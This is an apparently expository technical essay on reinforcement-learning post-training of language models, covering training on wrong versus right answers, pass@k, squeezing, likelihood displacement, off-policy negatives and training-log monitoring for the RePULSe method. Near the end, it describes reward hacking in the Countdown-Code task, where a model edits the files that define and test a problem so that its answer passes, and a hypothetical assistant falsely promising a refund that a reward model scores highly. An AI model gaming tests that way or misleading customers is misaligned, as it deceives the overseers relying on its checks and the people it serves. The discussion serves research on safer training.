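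Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If it always solves one and never the other, both are 50%. At k = 256, a problem that the model solves once in 100 tries counts as solved 92% of the time.

The table gives the results for the 7B model. AIME 2025 has 30 competition problems and AMC23 has 40. Weighted-REINFORCE, described below, is a compromise between the two halves.

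| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Negatives only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Positives only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
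| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, negative-only training gained 12.5 points in pass@1, nearly as much as PPO's 13.4, and lost nothing at pass@256. Positive-only training lost 5.7 points at pass@256 and already scored below the untrained model at k = 4.

These figures are good evidence that negative-only training preserves the range of problems a model can solve, but weak evidence that it extends that range. At k = 256, the negative-only model only tied with the base model on MATH and AMC23. Its lead on AIME is 16 problems to 14, which could easily be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A trained model does not guess at random, but more varied answers still produce more correct answers by luck. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports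 that models often reach right answers through poor reasoning, particularly on problems they rarely solved before training.

Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, followed the same pattern as pass@k. On held-out problems, it stayed close to the base model's level throughout negative-only training and fell quickly during positive-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. With positive-only training, the model got all eight answers right on more of the training problems, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting.

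PPO and GRPO used a small KL penalty and the single-sign methods used none, so the comparison between them is slightly confounded. All the methods used the same small entropy bonus, so the bonus cannot explain the gap between training on positives and training on negatives.

### Weighted-REINFORCE

Negative-only training scored slightly below the best methods at pass@1. Weighted-REINFORCE trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. It tied with PPO for the best pass@1 on MATH, and on AIME it had or shared the best score at every k except 1.

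The factor of 0.1 matters most on hard problems. When a model solves a problem one time in eight, subtracting the average reward gives a right answer seven times as much weight as a wrong one, while Weighted-REINFORCE gives it a tenth as much weight as a wrong one. The two methods give the same relative weights only when the model solves a problem ten times out of eleven. After a rare success on a hard problem, subtracting the average reward therefore moves the model a long way towards that particular solution, while Weighted-REINFORCE moves it only a little.

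### Where the removed probability goes

Zhu and colleagues attribute their results to the redistribution described in the first section, in which most of a suppressed token's probability moves to alternatives that were already probable. An entropy bonus also spreads probability, but it reduces the probability of any token much more probable than average, even a correct one, and it can increase the probability of implausible tokens because they are improbable.

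Whether redistribution helps depends on which answer is the model's next most likely. If a model answers a problem with 12 in 90% of samples, 18 in 9% and 15 in 1%, suppressing 12 raises the logit of 18 nine times as much as that of 15. The model improves quickly if 18 is correct, but if 15 is correct, training has to suppress 18 as well before 15 gains much.

If all of the model's answers are wrong, negative-only training suppresses every sample equally. Individual updates move probability among wrong answers, but their average effect is zero. If the model produces a right answer only once in 10,000 tries, training raises that answer's probability very little on average, for the same reason that policy gradient hardly affects a rare bad output.

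Qwen3-4B is a favourable case for suppression. The model can reason at length in a "thinking" mode or answer without it, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in non-thinking mode. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. GRPO reached 93.9%, while positive-only training did not improve the model. Suppression made it easier to elicit reasoning ability that the model already had.

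*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* gives an example of the unfavourable case in ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards. On some problems, which the paper calls unlearnable, reasoning quality stayed low throughout training. Training only on easier problems that the model could learn did not help with them either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning before this kind of training.

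### Tests on three kinds of base model

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on a mathematics model, a general pretrained model and a model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The reference method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and skips problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

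| Base model | Positives only | Negatives only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Guesses answers without reasoning | Fluctuates, then writes garbled text | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

Zhu and colleagues' main result held only on the model they had used. Even there, training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO at pass@32 but did not beat it. On the other two models, training needed both right and wrong answers.

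The training setup may account for part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 updates, compared with four in the earlier study. The later updates suppress answers sampled from a slightly older version of the policy. On problems where every answer is wrong, this suppression no longer averages out to zero and pushes the policy away from all its recent answers. Tang and colleagues also used a different training set and trained for 300 steps. Zhu and colleagues themselves saw performance decline in long negative-only runs.

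Weighted-REINFORCE held up better than negative-only training. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, a science benchmark and a programming benchmark.

| Base model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

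The advantage over DAPO is only about one point, but it appears on all three models, including the one that produced garbled text when trained on negatives alone. A small amount of positive reinforcement seems to be enough to prevent that failure. The absolute scores are probably a little too high, because Tang and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its average score on these same benchmarks.

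Their own method, A3PO, starts by doubling the weight of the most probable tokens in wrong answers and the least probable tokens in right ones, then reduces the extra weight to zero over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, either weighting alone added 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmarks, and both together added 4.9.

Tang and colleagues also varied the balance between right and wrong answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio of the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size, and the best result came from halving the usual weight of right answers relative to wrong ones. This 0.5 is not directly comparable with the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE, because Tang and colleagues applied it after subtracting the group's average reward. On a problem that the model solved one time in eight, a right answer still had 3.5 times the weight of a wrong one.

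### Plausible wrong answers

Every wrong answer receives the same reward, whether it contains a subtle mistake or is nonsense. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn more from the subtle mistakes. They trained a separate model to produce these, somewhat as RePULSe trains a proposal. This model received the highest reward for well-formatted answers with convincing reasoning and a wrong result, and −1 for badly formatted answers. They then applied DPO to models that had already finished reinforcement learning, pairing each model's own right answers with the plausible wrong ones.

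The table compares this with DPO on ordinary wrong answers. Its averages over seven benchmarks are recalculated from the individual scores because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Plus ordinary wrong answers | Plus plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
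| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse. Plausible wrong answers made them slightly better, but the 7B model gained only about 0.5 points, well short of the 2.03% that Di and colleagues report in their abstract. That gain comes entirely from ARC, a set of school science questions, where the score rose from 85.7 to 90.4. The average over the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

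These results qualify the case for suppression but don't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who suppressed newly sampled wrong answers during reinforcement learning. Di and colleagues applied DPO to models that had already been through reinforcement learning. They reported no pass@k curve or entropy measurement, so their scores don't show how the variety of outputs changed.

*ResRL* (2026) argues that when a wrong answer overlaps in meaning with a right one, suppressing it also makes the right one less likely. Its method takes the model's internal representation of a wrong answer, removes the part that right answers share, and suppresses only what remains. Plausible wrong answers may therefore be the most useful ones to suppress only if the training method can isolate the mistake.

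### Training for pass@k directly

If the aim is a high pass@k, a trainer can also optimise it directly. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show what this does to the update. If u is the probability of solving a problem in one try, the probability of solving it in k tries is 1 − (1 − u)^k, and differentiating gives

gradient of pass@k = k · (1 − u)^(k−1) · (gradient of u)

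For k = 8, the factor multiplying the ordinary gradient is 3.8 when the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 0.06 at 50% and almost zero at 90%. Training for pass@k therefore amounts to giving less weight to problems that the model already solves fairly often. It cannot help with a problem that the model never solves, because the gradient of u is zero there.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also work out what other weightings optimise. Suppose an update multiplies the average gradient over right answers by w₊(u) and subtracts the average gradient over wrong answers times w₋(u). With enough samples per problem, it maximises a function F of the success rate whose slope is

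F′(u) = w₊(u)/u + w₋(u)/(1 − u)

For Weighted-REINFORCE, w₊ is 0.1u and w₋ is 1 − u, so the slope is 1.1 at every success rate. The method therefore optimizes average accuracy, as ordinary REINFORCE does. In GRPO, doubling the weight of wrong answers gives the ratio of 0.5 that worked best for Tang and colleagues, and makes the slope (1 + u)/√(u(1 − u)). This slope is 1.7 times as large for a problem the model solves seven times in eight as for one it solves once in eight, whereas in plain GRPO the two are equal. The extra weight on wrong answers thus shifts GRPO's emphasis towards easy problems, whereas pass@k favours hard ones.

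Suppression and direct pass@k training must therefore preserve variety in different ways. Direct training changes the objective, while suppression, which puts extra weight on wrong answers, seems to work through effects that disappear with unlimited samples, such as random drift between equally good methods. If so, the advantage of suppression should shrink as more answers are sampled per problem, though none of these studies tested that.

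### Variety and useful exploration

Tang and colleagues counted the short word sequences in a model's answers that had not appeared earlier in training. Negative-only training produced the most new sequences and positive-only training the fewest. But more variety is not always better, because garbled text is also full of new sequences and the count doesn't distinguish it from a new line of reasoning.

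*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on successful answers alone, using a controlled task where every step can be identified as valid or spurious. Both methods produced many new kinds of step, including valid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning found many more of the valid ones, while training on successes alone accumulated many more spurious ones. A successful answer can contain a spurious step that happened to do no harm, and training on the whole answer reinforces that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses failed answers, which allows it to remove such steps.

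Suppressing wrong answers is most likely to widen useful exploration when a model's mistakes are common, the model already gives some probability to a better answer, and a little positive reinforcement keeps its output from becoming incoherent. It helps little on problems the model almost never solves, and it harms some models when used without positive reinforcement.

### Carrying the results over to rare harmful outputs

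None of these studies measured rare harmful outputs, but their results still bear on RePULSe. Encouragingly, the model seldom lacks a good alternative when harmful outputs are rare. If a shop's AI assistant insults one customer in a million, nearly all the probability taken from the insult goes to decent replies. An adversarial prompt that makes most replies harmful is a harder case, because much of the probability could go to other harmful replies.

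Suppressing rare harmful outputs probably does not bring the same benefit for exploration. Tang and colleagues found that suppressing the most probable tokens in wrong answers more strongly raised entropy, while doing the same to the least probable tokens lowered it. This agrees with the earlier three-token example, in which suppressing the rarest token made the most common one even more dominant. A rare harmful output is usually rare because of a few improbable tokens, so suppressing it should make the policy slightly less varied.

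Reward models also blur the distinction between positives and negatives. Zhu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer in mathematics is always wrong, but a reward model's score may count as good or bad depending on the rest of the batch, as with the vague reply in the first section. Their results do not show how strongly a trainer should suppress a reply that is merely worse than the others.

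High pass@k can be a drawback for safety. Keeping rare outputs is useful when someone can check 300 answers and pick the one that is right, but harmful when every reply goes to a customer and one in 300 is an insult. Negative-only training suppresses only the mistakes that the policy makes during training, and 300 batches of 8,192 answers would contain a one-in-a-million failure only two or three times. Success with common mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a learned proposal can remove rare ones.

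## How suppression destabilises training and how to notice

Suppression can damage outputs it wasn't meant to change. Tang and colleagues found that one model began producing garbled text when it trained only on its wrong answers. In the toy experiment of Zhao and colleagues, unsuitable values of α early in training could ruin the policy. Such damage has several causes, which need different remedies and show up differently in the training logs.

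### Descent without a floor

Log-probability has no lower bound, so descending it keeps moving the parameters after the bad output's probability has become negligible. In the two-output model at α = 0.1, another 100 time units reduce an output's probability from one in a million to one in 22 billion. No user would notice the difference, but in a real network the updates also move parameters that produce good outputs. Ordinary gradient descent minimises a well-defined loss and has convergence guarantees. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that many methods of this kind just reverse the sign of the learning rate, which gives no such guarantee.

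Adam can make the problem worse late in training. It divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so once the policy-gradient term has shrunk, even a small, steady gradient from suppression can produce full-sized steps.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K training set, then trained it on these solutions using plain REINFORCE with a reward of +1 or −1 and no KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions did not state an answer in the required form. All the training solutions came from the starting model, so training kept lowering the probability of mistakes that the policy had stopped making. The same can happen with a learned proposal, which keeps supplying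 outputs that have become rare.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose norm (overall length) exceeds a set limit, offers some protection. In another run, Le Roux and colleagues weighted each solution by the ratio of its current probability to its original one. The gradient norm grew as the policy moved away from the data, but accuracy did not suffer with a limit of 1 and about a third of the solutions wrong. When they raised the limit to 100 and the share of wrong solutions to 60%, the trained model produced bad reasoning 31% of the time, up from 12% before training. They changed both settings together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

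At the usual setting, PPO's clipping instead stops pushing an output's probability down once it has fallen by 20% since sampling. On the same GSM8K data, PPO soon stopped improving because most solutions' probabilities had moved outside the permitted range. Clipping would have no effect in RePULSe because each batch is used for only one update, and the probabilities haven't changed since sampling when that update is computed.

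A bounded loss such as NPO removes the cause of the instability, because it pushes an output's probability down less strongly as the output becomes rarer. A simpler safeguard would be to skip any output whose probability has already fallen below its value under the reference model by a set factor. Like NPO, this requires an extra pass of the reference model, and nobody seems to have tested it in RePULSe.

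### Probability piles up on the favourite

In the earlier three-token example, suppressing the rarest token mostly benefited the most common one. A short calculation shows which tokens gain in general. If the suppressed token has a negligible probability and the step is small, the log-probability of any other token v changes by

change in log p(v) = step size × ( p(v) − sum over u of p(u)² )

A token gains only if its probability is above the sum of all the tokens' squared probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.42, so the most likely token gains and the other three lose. With 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum is 0.26, so the first two tokens gain. The sum rises as the most likely token's probability grows, which makes it harder for any other token to gain.

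Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that when a simple softmax classifier is trained to suppress a label, that label always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining labels always gains some. The effect is stronger when the distribution is peaked and when the suppressed label is already unlikely.

They then looked for it in Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained these with DPO on 5,000 fixed preference pairs and tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The rejected answers became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred answers and rephrased versions of both. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred answers.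 The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer when strung together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them may explain why some trained models repeat phrases.

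RePULSe looks like an unfavourable case by this account, because its proposal searches for outputs that the policy is unlikely to produce. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but often not by enough. Reducing it further would be sensible for DPO, but a suppression term that excluded outputs because they were already unlikely would have little left to suppress.

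Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to start with supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 60% of the time. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. The remedy suits rejected answers that are merely second-best, but with harmful outputs it would first train the policy to produce them.

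A KL penalty is more suitable, because the policy samples the favourite all the time. Suppose a prompt has two equally good replies, to which the reference model gives 60% and 40%, and the proposal always finds a very rare bad one. If each reply has its own logit, training eventually brings the favourite to the following share.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 100% | 73% | 60.5% |
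| α = 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 61.1% |

At κ = 0.2, the KL penalty can keep the first reply from displacing the second only while α is below about 0.105. Above that, the second reply eventually disappears, although it is as good as the first and was never suppressed. The exact limit won't apply to a real model with many replies and shared parameters, but the example shows why a developer who weakens the penalty may also have to reduce α. Le Roux and colleagues warn that the penalty also slows learning and needs its own tuning.

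### Good answers that resemble bad ones

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even with a single prompt and one-word answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

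| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The shift in the first row is harmless because the probability moved to another form of the same word. In the other rows, some of it moved to words with the opposite meaning.

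This happens because a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the model's internal state, and training on a pair moves that state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. For example, if the preferred token "No" has the vector (2, 1) and the rejected token "Never" has (3, 0), the state moves along (−1, 1). This changes the logit of "No" by −1 and that of "Never" by −3. If a third token, "Yes", has the vector (−2, 1), its logit changes by +3. The loss improves because the gap between "No" and "Never" widens, even though the logit of "No" falls and that of "Yes" rises.

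Gradient descent on the log-probability of "Never" alone has almost the same effect if the model nearly always answers "No". It moves the state away from the vector for "Never" and towards the average vector of the words the model would write, which is then close to the vector for "No". Razin and colleagues studied preference training, but the problem can therefore also affect a suppression term.

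They also found it in safety training. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the benchmark SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they scored each pair by summing the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer, taking the dot product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means the model's internal states for the two answers are similar. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding supervised training on the preferred answers.

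Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a milder form of this effect in GRPO, where the model samples its own answers. They tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. For each problem, they made one GRPO update from the same starting point and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers. It barely rose on some problems and fell on others. Leaving the wrong answers out of the update made the gain several times larger on many of these problems.

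On the affected problems, the model's wrong solutions tended to be nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution listed the primes correctly but omitted 29 when picking out the odd ones, and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised every token of that solution equally, including the correct steps.

Dropping all wrong answers is a poor remedy, since it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues instead score each token in a wrong answer by how similar its internal state and prediction error are to those of tokens in the right answers, and weaken the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. On every problem in their one-update test, removing the penalty on these tokens raised the log-probability of the right answers more than ordinary GRPO did. Removing it from the same number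 of random tokens helped much less.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. The average score rose in all five full training comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, from 33.9 to 36.3 with Qwen2.5-3B, comes entirely from AMC, where the model solved five more of the 40 problems. Its scores fell on two larger benchmarks, MATH500 and Olympiad.

RePULSe could use a similar method, since its policy-gradient batch already contains good replies to the same prompts. The method may also be more necessary in RePULSe. According to the theory in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which is about models that call tools, wrong answers do more harm to right ones when the wrong answers already have low probability and when the model's internal states for the two are similar. A polite reply that reveals another customer's address would meet both conditions.

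### Negatives from another policy

Arnal and colleagues argue that a model has less to learn from another policy's failures, because it might never have made them itself. Their theory shows what can go wrong if training uses such failures. The trainer draws outputs from a fixed policy and multiplies each ∇log p by the reward minus a baseline. Suppose the fixed policy gives right answer A 50% of the time, right answer B 30% and a wrong answer 20%, so its average reward is 0.8. If each answer has its own logit, the trained policy ends up as follows.

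| Baseline | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As the baseline rises, the trained policy gives probability to fewer answers. Once the baseline exceeds the average reward, the outcome depends on where training starts and can be worse than the policy that supplied the data. Log-probability descent gives every sample a weight of −1, as if the baseline were always one point above the reward. RePULSe's suppression term alone is therefore outside the range where Arnal and colleagues can guarantee an improvement, so the policy-gradient term and the KL penalty have to keep the policy useful.

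One remedy is to set the baseline below the average reward, though a very low baseline slows learning. Lowering the baseline adds imitation of the sampled outputs, which *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) presents as an alternative to clipping. In an independent comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the lower baseline raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 46.4 to 48.4, with large gains on MATH500 and GSM8K. But it did worse than GRPO on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

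Le Roux and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. On GSM8K and MATH, their method worked best when right answers made up 10% to 20% of the effective training data. In a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a baseline of 0.7 gives right answers a weight of 0.3 and wrong ones 1.7, so right answers make up 15% of the effective data. Training only on right answers was stable but clearly less accurate.

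The two results are compatible because Le Roux and colleagues give each wrong answer an extra weight equal to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, capped at one. If the policy has become 1,000 times less likely to write a mistake, the push against that mistake is 1,000 times weaker. They prove that the objective is bounded if this weight can fall to zero, and unbounded if it has any positive minimum. Arnal and colleagues use no such weight, so they need the lower baseline for protection.

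Even slightly old samples can unbalance the losses on good and bad answers. In asynchronous training, some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the answers come from an earlier version of the policy. *ASymPO* (2026) explains how the two losses then diverge if the trainer doesn't use the earlier version's probabilities. Suppose a group has two right answers with advantages of +1 and two wrong ones with advantages of −1. If the average negative log-probability per token is 0.5 for the right answers and 1.5 for the wrong ones, the wrong answers contribute three times as much to the loss. The advantages still sum to zero, so checking them alone would not reveal the imbalance.

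### How far importance weights protect RePULSe

RePULSe's proposal distribution differs from the policy by design, so all samples drawn from it are off-policy. The self-normalised weights reduce two of the resulting dangers. They favour bad outputs that the policy is still relatively likely to write, which partly addresses Arnal and colleagues' objection, and they prevent a single extreme ratio from causing a huge step.

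However, the weights always sum to one, so they do not make the push against bad outputs fade as those outputs become less likely. Suppose the proposal produces two insults equally often, and the policy gives each a probability of one in a million. If training cuts both probabilities to one in a billion, each insult still gets half the total weight.

Le Roux and colleagues' weights would make the push on a bad output fade, but they would also remove the reason for having a suppression term. The push would again be proportional to the output's probability under the policy, so the slow 1/t decay of ordinary policy gradient would return. A method that keeps pushing at full strength on ever rarer outputs cannot have a bounded objective. NPO with a small κ is a compromise between sustaining the push and bounding the objective.

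### What to log during training

Average reward is a poor warning signal because it can hold steady while the policy loses variety or good alternative answers. The following quantities are more informative.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability per token of a fixed set of good answers | Falls, or rises more slowly than without suppression | Overlap with bad outputs | Weaker penalty on shared tokens |
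| Probabilities of the model's top few tokens | The favourite climbs while the others shrink | Squeezing | Higher κ or lower α |
| Entropy | Falls steadily, or jumps | Squeezing, or incoherent text | Higher κ or lower α |
| Log-probability of known bad outputs | Still falling long after they are negligible | Descent without a floor | A bounded loss |
| Gradient norm before clipping, for each loss term | The suppression term grows or dominates | Descent without a floor, or old negatives | Gradient clipping, fresher samples |
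| Output length and share of malformed outputs | Sudden change | General collapse | An earlier checkpoint and a lower α |

The log-probabilities take little compute because the model only has to score stored text, not generate it. Ren and Sutherland computed them for 500 prompts every 25 updates. Their stored answers included rephrased versions, answers to other questions and random strings of words. This mixture helps identify the cause of a fall in probability. Overlap is the likely cause if only the good answers that resemble bad ones lose probability, whereas a fall in nearly everything except the most probable tokens suggests squeezing.

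Entropy can stay the same when the probabilities of the most likely tokens change. For example, if the probabilities of three tokens go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a different token becomes the most likely but the entropy is unchanged. For this reason, *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) recommends tracking the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

Output length is also an ambiguous sign of instability. In one of Deng and colleagues' runs, answers became steadily shorter because the model's context window was too small for long ones, so the shortening was not evidence of damage from negative gradients.

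None of these studies gives a threshold at which a trainer should intervene, and the normal range depends on the model and the task, so a control is more useful than a fixed limit. The trainer can update one copy of a saved checkpoint with suppression and another with α = 0, using the same policy samples, then compare the log-probabilities of the good answers. Deng and colleagues isolated the effect of wrong answers in much the same way. Slow changes such as squeezing only show up in a longer comparison run.

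## When the reward is wrong

Suppression can do harm if the reward is wrong, even when it runs smoothly. The best-known problem is reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to measure. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small task in which hacks are easy to identify. The model has to combine a few given numbers into a target number, but it can also edit the files that define the problem and test the answer. An answer is a hack if it passes the test without solving the original problem.

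A hack is a bad output with a high reward. A reward can also wrongly give an acceptable output a low score.

| Error | Policy-gradient term | Suppression term |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output scored high | Raises its probability when the policy samples it | Gives it almost no weight |
| Acceptable output scored low | Lowers its probability when the policy samples it | Lowers it steadily, with a proposal trained to find it |

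Suppose the shop's assistant falsely promises a refund and the reward model scores the reply 4. The suppression term hardly affects this reply, and policy gradient makes it more common.

Now suppose the parcel really is lost, and the reward model scores the honest reply −6 because people dislike bad news. If the assistant gives that reply 1% of the time and the insult 0.1% of the time, the honest reply gets 91% of their combined weight. Ordinary training would also penalise the honest reply, but only as often as the policy sampled it. A learned proposal removes that limit, so the same scoring mistake does more damage.

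### Degenerate outputs in RePULSe

Near the end of RePULSe's toy experiment, typical continuations of "This man is a" were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which are not toxic but are meaningless. Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier that supplied the reward and to the lack of a term to preserve fluency. The suppression term could not correct the repetition because the classifier gave these outputs high rewards. With a KL coefficient of 10, the outputs were varied and made sense, such as "good man" and "college professor".

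The larger models' outputs have less obvious flaws. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained SmolLM policy replied that this was a fascinating question and that it had no personal experiences or emotions, then reached the 20-token limit at the word "but". Its published replies to all four harmful prompts follow this pattern of neither helping nor refusing, and the reward model never scored any text past the limit. The Llama policy plainly refused the same requests, but in reply to a harmless prompt it advised making sure that a drain has no blockages before using a plunger on it.

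The proposal's outputs suggest that suppression sometimes acts on nearly acceptable text. For a prompt about the health benefits of drinking water, the SmolLM proposal generated the claim that water has several, "as a simple and natural alternative to traditional medications". Apart from the odd comparison with medicine, this resembles the policy's own answer. On a harmless prompt, there may be nothing worse to suppress. The Llama proposal, however, produced nonsense about heavy metals in urine for the same question, which is a more suitable target.

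### When only failures are reliable

Some checks make nearly all their mistakes in one direction. A program that fails a valid unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on cases the tests do not cover. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it by comparing partial checks with full test suites or answer keys. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B before training.

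| Benchmark | Partial check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and allowed values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model's own review | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

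CodeContests problems have an average of 1.9 public tests, compared with 12 in the full suite. The check for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, does not use the clues. On OlympiadBench, the model reviewed its own solutions and was told to reject one only if it found a specific error that changes the answer.

GRPO rewards every answer that passes, so it directly reinforces wrong ones too. Negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, trains only on failures. For a group of G answers to one problem, of which c pass, the loss is

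L_NOPO = (c/G)^γ · (1/G) · (sum over failed answers s of L_NPO(s))

L_NPO is the bounded loss from negative preference optimisation, here with κ = 0.1. The exponent γ is normally 1. Passing answers affect the loss only through their number, c.

Each failure is weighted by the fraction of answers in its group that succeed. In a group of 16 answers with 12 failures, each failure gets a weight of 4/16, for a total of 3. Four failures at 12/16 each also total 3. The total is highest, at 4, when half the answers fail. It is zero when they all fail, since nothing in the group then indicates where the removed probability should go. Without this weight, the push against failures would be strongest when every answer fails.

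The table compares the methods on Qwen3-4B, evaluated with the full tests or answer keys. The average covers all five benchmarks. Weighted-REINFORCE also trains on passing answers, at a tenth of the weight it gives failures.

| Training | Average, pass@16 | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.85 | 25.04 | 51.05 | 26.03 | 42.29 |
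| GRPO | 48.93 | 37.23 | 48.54 | 29.40 | 41.71 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 50.69 | 22.39 | 63.60 | 26.21 | 48.57 |
| NOPO | 52.86 | 26.87 | 66.95 | 25.33 | 50.86 |

NOPO also had the best average on Qwen3-8B, at 52.13 compared with GRPO's 48.27. It beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points on the code and logic benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, where the check caught few wrong answers, NOPO was 0.9 points ahead with the smaller model and 0.5 behind with the larger one.

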